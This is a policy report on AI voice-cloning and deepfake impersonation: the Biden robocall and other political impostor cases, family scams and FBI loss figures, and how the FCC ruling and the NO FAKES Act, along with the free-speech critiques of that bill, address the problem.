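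One answer is to make the software label its output with a watermark, a hidden signal that another program can detect. However, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts strongly dispute whether watermarks can be made reliable, particularly for text. Even a reliable watermark would protect the victim of a phone scam only if a program checked the call for it, and the scammer could choose a cloning tool that doesn't add one.

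Guha and colleagues use the term "regulatory mismatch" for rules aimed at something other than the source of the harm. Their main example is restricting language models to prevent biological weapons, when controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more. A similar argument applies to voice fraud. A bank that calls a customer back on a known number before making an unusual transfer could stop a scam regardless of which program produced the voice.

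Montgomery's approach fits impersonation better than licensing does. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, whatever the underlying technology, so a rule against impersonation could apply to any cloning tool. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. That is a serious problem for a regulator deciding in advance which tools to allow, but much less so for a court judging what somebody did with one. Wheeler noted that fraud is already illegal with or without AI, though that helps only if investigators can find the fraudster.

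Liability for toolmakers could fill that gap, since a company is easier to find than an anonymous caller. Hawley proposed letting anyone harmed by generative AI sue in federal court. Marcus replied that litigation "can take a decade or more" and that it was unclear which laws applied, but he didn't want to rule it out. It is also hard to hold the maker of a freely downloadable tool responsible for what strangers do with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the July hearing that once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "It is entirely out of your hands" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*). On the same problem, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that open-source developers had to start thinking about whether they should be liable for releasing something "ripe for misuse".

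## Has the danger come about, and what has been done?

### Fakes of politicians

Someone had already tried a fake surrender like the one Blumenthal asked his audience to imagine. On March 16, 2022, a video appeared in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. It spread on social media, and hackers put it on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24.

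The fake Zelensky video did little damage, and no soldier is known to have surrendered because of it. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that a fake like this might appear, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video rejecting it. Viewers also noticed that the head in the fake looked wrong on the body and that the voice was too deep. A better voice clone would have removed the second clue, and few people can answer a fake as quickly as a president whose war is already world news.

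On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received an automated call with a more convincing fake, a clone of President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then. The calls falsely appeared to come from a Democrat involved in the write-in campaign for Biden.

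Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted that he was behind the calls. He had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the calls. Kramer said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. Blumenthal had the same aim, but unlike Kramer, he told his listeners that his recording was fake as soon as it ended.

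The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million under a law against deceptive caller ID. He could therefore have faced the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't approved it. He also argued that the recording never gave Biden's name, though the voice was enough to tell people who was supposedly speaking.

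Nobody seems to have established how many voters believed the call or stayed home because of it. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

In September 2024, Senator Ben Cardin of Maryland, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with an impostor who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin had met Kuleba before, and the likeness was good enough to get a conversation going. He became suspicious when the man asked politically loaded questions about the coming US election and pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call and alerted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller wasn't Kuleba.

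In June 2025 someone impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. Officials believed the voice was AI-generated. They described the attempts as unsophisticated and unsuccessful, and didn't know who was responsible.

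The impostors in these last two cases wanted a private conversation, probably to obtain information, whereas Blumenthal had imagined a public statement that would mislead a large audience. A private fake can go unnoticed for longer because nobody else hears it. Cardin caught his impostor because the questions were strange, so a more patient caller might have learned more. Successful fakes are harder to count than failed ones, since someone who never realizes a call was fake has no reason to report it.

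### Fraud against families

Ordinary people have lost money to similar tricks. On July 29, 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of California told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that scammers had cloned her daughter's voice and claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her. "It was absolutely her voice," Del Mastro said. The ordeal lasted five and a half hours, and she transferred $5,400 before she learned that her daughter was safe, according to IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026).

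IANS mentions no recording or technical analysis of the call, so the evidence for a clone is that a mother recognized her daughter's voice. She may well be right, since a clone needs little audio. But fake kidnapping calls are older than voice cloning, and a terrified parent could mistake a stranger's screams for her child's.

Similar caution applies to a New Hampshire case that Senator Maggie Hassan cited in April 2026. A New York man went to prison for his part in a scheme that took about $20,000 from three families by convincing them that a relative needed bail money. Victims believed that AI had imitated their relatives, and one described "my son's voice full of terror", according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026).

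When someone's likeness is stolen, other people may be the ones who lose money. At the July hearing, David Amron, a Los Angeles surgeon, described a deepfake video in which he appeared to endorse a fake medical product. He was concerned that patients who trusted him might put off real treatment.

The best-known figure for these losses comes from the FBI's report on internet crime in 2025, the first to count AI-related complaints separately. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Most of that money was lost to investment fraud, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. At the July hearing, the committee's chairman, Rick Scott, quoted a much larger sum, $7.7 billion, but AARP explains that this is what people aged 60 and over lost to internet crime of every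 kind.

| Losses reported to the FBI for 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| $20.9 billion | All internet crime |
| $7.7 billion | All internet crime against people aged 60 and over |
| $893 million | Complaints that refer to AI, from people of any age |
| $632 million | The part of the AI figure that was investment fraud |

The AI figure is about 4% of all reported losses. It isn't a total for voice cloning, because it also includes fake profiles, documents and videos. The $261 million left after removing investment fraud still includes all of these. The FBI's $797.9 million figure for government impersonation doesn't isolate voice cloning either, because it includes impostors who used no AI.

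These totals depend on what victims notice. PPC Land describes the $893 million as losses from schemes "referencing AI", and someone who never suspected a clone wouldn't mention one. iTnews reported that the FBI acknowledged the true figure could be higher. Some people may also blame AI wrongly, so the number is a rough measure of suspected AI fraud.

Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told the Aging Committee that generative AI was "industrialising" traditional scams rather than replacing them. That fits the known cases well. Scammers have long claimed that a child has been kidnapped or that a relative needs bail, and a familiar voice makes these stories harder to doubt.

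### What Blumenthal did next

At another hearing in July 2023, Blumenthal recalled how his clip had frightened people, and on September 8 he and Hawley published their framework for an AI law. Besides the licensing scheme, it proposed giving people a right to know when they are dealing with an AI and requiring AI companies to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. It also called on Congress to ban certain harms directly, including election interference and sexually explicit deepfakes of real people.

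The framework was only an outline of a law, and Congress has not enacted it.

On April 16, 2024, less than three months after the Biden robocall, Blumenthal chaired the hearing on election deepfakes where a detection company tested the audience with fake clips of him. New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, testified. Blumenthal could now discuss a cloned voice that had gone out to real voters, whereas in 2023 he had needed to make a fake and ask his audience to imagine a worse one.

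### Robocalls and cloning companies

On February 8, 2024, within three weeks of the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts robocalls. Callers generally need a person's consent before using such a voice in an automated call. The agency had begun an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, and nothing suggests that Blumenthal's demonstration prompted the ruling.

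The ruling makes it easier to act against a mass robocall like Kramer's, even if the caller ID is genuine. It helps much less in the other cases, because Cardin's impostor used Zoom, Rubio's used Signal, and a rule about consent to robocalls won't deter someone who is willing to fake a kidnapping.

On April 16, 2026, Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED to ask what they were doing to stop scammers from using their voice-cloning tools. The committee cites two investigations as reasons for her concern. In 2024 the news outlet Proof examined eight popular cloning platforms and found few safeguards against cloning people's voices without their consent. In March 2025 Consumer Reports found that most of the leading products had no technical way to prevent it.

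A company could, for example, require the speaker to read out a random sentence before it makes a clone, which would stop someone from making one just by uploading a senator's speeches. But Hassan's letters were requests for information and placed no legal duty on the companies.

### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The most developed federal proposal on cloned voices is the NO FAKES (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) Act. Its sponsors released a first draft in 2023, according to Tech Policy Press, and a revised version in May 2026. Donaldson (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on June 18.

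The U.S. Senate's official record, *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), lists Blumenthal among the sponsors, along with Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hirono and Durbin, who all took part in the May 2023 hearing. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), doesn't mention Blumenthal's clip. Its list of the bill's supporters includes OpenAI and IBM, the two companies that testified at the hearing, but none of the four cloning companies that Hassan wrote to.

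The bill would give everyone a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A substitute text by Coons and Blackburn, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. To qualify, a replica must show the person in something they didn't perform, or materially change the character of something they did.

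Anyone who knowingly made such a replica available to the public without permission could be sued. An individual would owe at least $5,000 for each fake work and a company at least $25,000, or the victim's actual losses plus the profits if those were greater. The victim could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring an online service to identify the person responsible, which might help with anonymous fakes.

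Online platforms would have to remove a replica once they received a valid complaint. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove matching copies that people uploaded later. A platform that broke the law despite a good-faith effort to follow these rules would owe $25,000 per work, but one that made no such effort could owe up to $750,000.

Blumenthal's demonstration would be legal under the bill because he agreed to the use of his voice. If a stranger posted a fake recording of Blumenthal praising Putin, he could demand its removal and sue, even if the recording was labeled as AI-generated. Nearly everyone at the 2023 hearing favored disclosure, but this bill is based on consent.

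The bill exempts replicas in genuine news and public affairs coverage, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also exempts documentaries and historical or biographical works, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

The bill seems poorly suited to phone scams, though Blackburn has presented it as a way to fight scammers. The Senate text covers replicas that someone displays, sends or otherwise makes available to the public. A cloned voice on a private call to one mother probably wouldn't count, and neither would Cardin's Zoom call. The fake advertisement with the Los Angeles surgeon would fit much better.

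The bill would not cover most general voice-cloning tools. It covers products that are primarily designed to copy specific, identified people without permission, that have little other commercial use, or that their makers promote for that purpose. A service that can clone any voice its customers upload has many legitimate uses, so its maker would probably not be liable when a customer misused it.

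### The argument over free speech

Opponents of the bill mostly accept that malicious fakes are a problem, but they think the bill would also suppress lawful speech. The digital rights group EFF joined the American Civil Liberties Union and others in urging the committee not to advance it. They argue that a platform can't easily tell whether a clip is satire, and that the threat of a large penalty will lead the platform to remove anything that draws a complaint.

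The bill's wording gives this argument a good deal of support. A platform that reasonably believes a clip isn't a digital replica would owe only actual damages. The bill doesn't similarly protect a platform that recognizes a replica but reasonably mistakes it for satire. The $750,000 that EFF mentions is the maximum for platforms that don't make a good-faith effort to comply, but even $25,000 is far more than most platforms could hope to earn from one user's joke.

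The sponsors added a way to challenge removals, but complaining is easier than appealing. A person who wants a clip taken down can sign the complaint electronically, while the person who posted it must sign the appeal in front of a notary and accept that a federal court can hear the case. The platform may then restore the clip, but must wait at least 14 days to do so. A parody posted in the last two weeks of an election campaign could therefore disappear until after the vote.

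False complaints would carry a penalty of at least $25,000, and someone who complained without considering the exemptions in good faith would also be liable. This might deter a politician from trying to have an obvious parody removed. But it could be hard to prove what the politician had considered, and the penalty would come too late for voters to see the clip before the election.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to the requirement that commentary and satire be "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest, because the First Amendment sets no such conditions. It cites Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, who argued in committee that the bill was needed to stop an AI-made advertisement attacking Becca Balint, a House member from his state. Welch said the advertisement "was not satire".

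That case is hard for both sides because Blumenthal warned about realistic fakes that make politicians appear to say things they didn't, but attacks on politicians are also the kind of speech the First Amendment protects most strongly. Whether the fake is deceptive depends largely on what viewers understand about it, and under the bill, labeling it as AI-generated is not a defense.

In *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, written about the 2025 version, the free-speech group FIRE imagined a teacher facing thousands of dollars in damages for showing fourth graders an AI-generated Ronald Reagan. That teacher would probably be safe under the 2026 text, which exempts accredited nonprofit schools that have no commercial purpose, along with their employees. A filmmaker who recreated Reagan's voice just as realistically would still have to worry about giving a false impression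 of authenticity.

EFF also fears that people will sign away the rights to their own voices, as a background actor might in a contract. The bill limits such licenses to 10 years for living adults and requires a signature and a reasonably specific description of how the replica will be used. It exempts union agreements that cover digital replicas. These limits help, but 10 years is a long time to lose control of one's voice.

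Coons called the bill a "real compromise", according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Several senators who let it through committee still wanted changes. Mike Lee of Utah warned that it might "inadvertently chill free speech", and Alex Padilla of California thought its duties for music services, game developers and platforms that host users' content needed more work.

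Those doubts held up the bill on September 30, 2026, when Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas blocked it. He questioned whether it might cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn replied that the bill was no threat to free speech and would target online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

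Cruz offered to keep working with Blackburn, but the Senate doesn't appear to have voted on the bill since. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill by late June. Cruz pointed instead to his own law against publishing sexually explicit images of people without their consent. That law covers both real and AI-generated images, but it wouldn't apply to a fake speech in a senator's voice.
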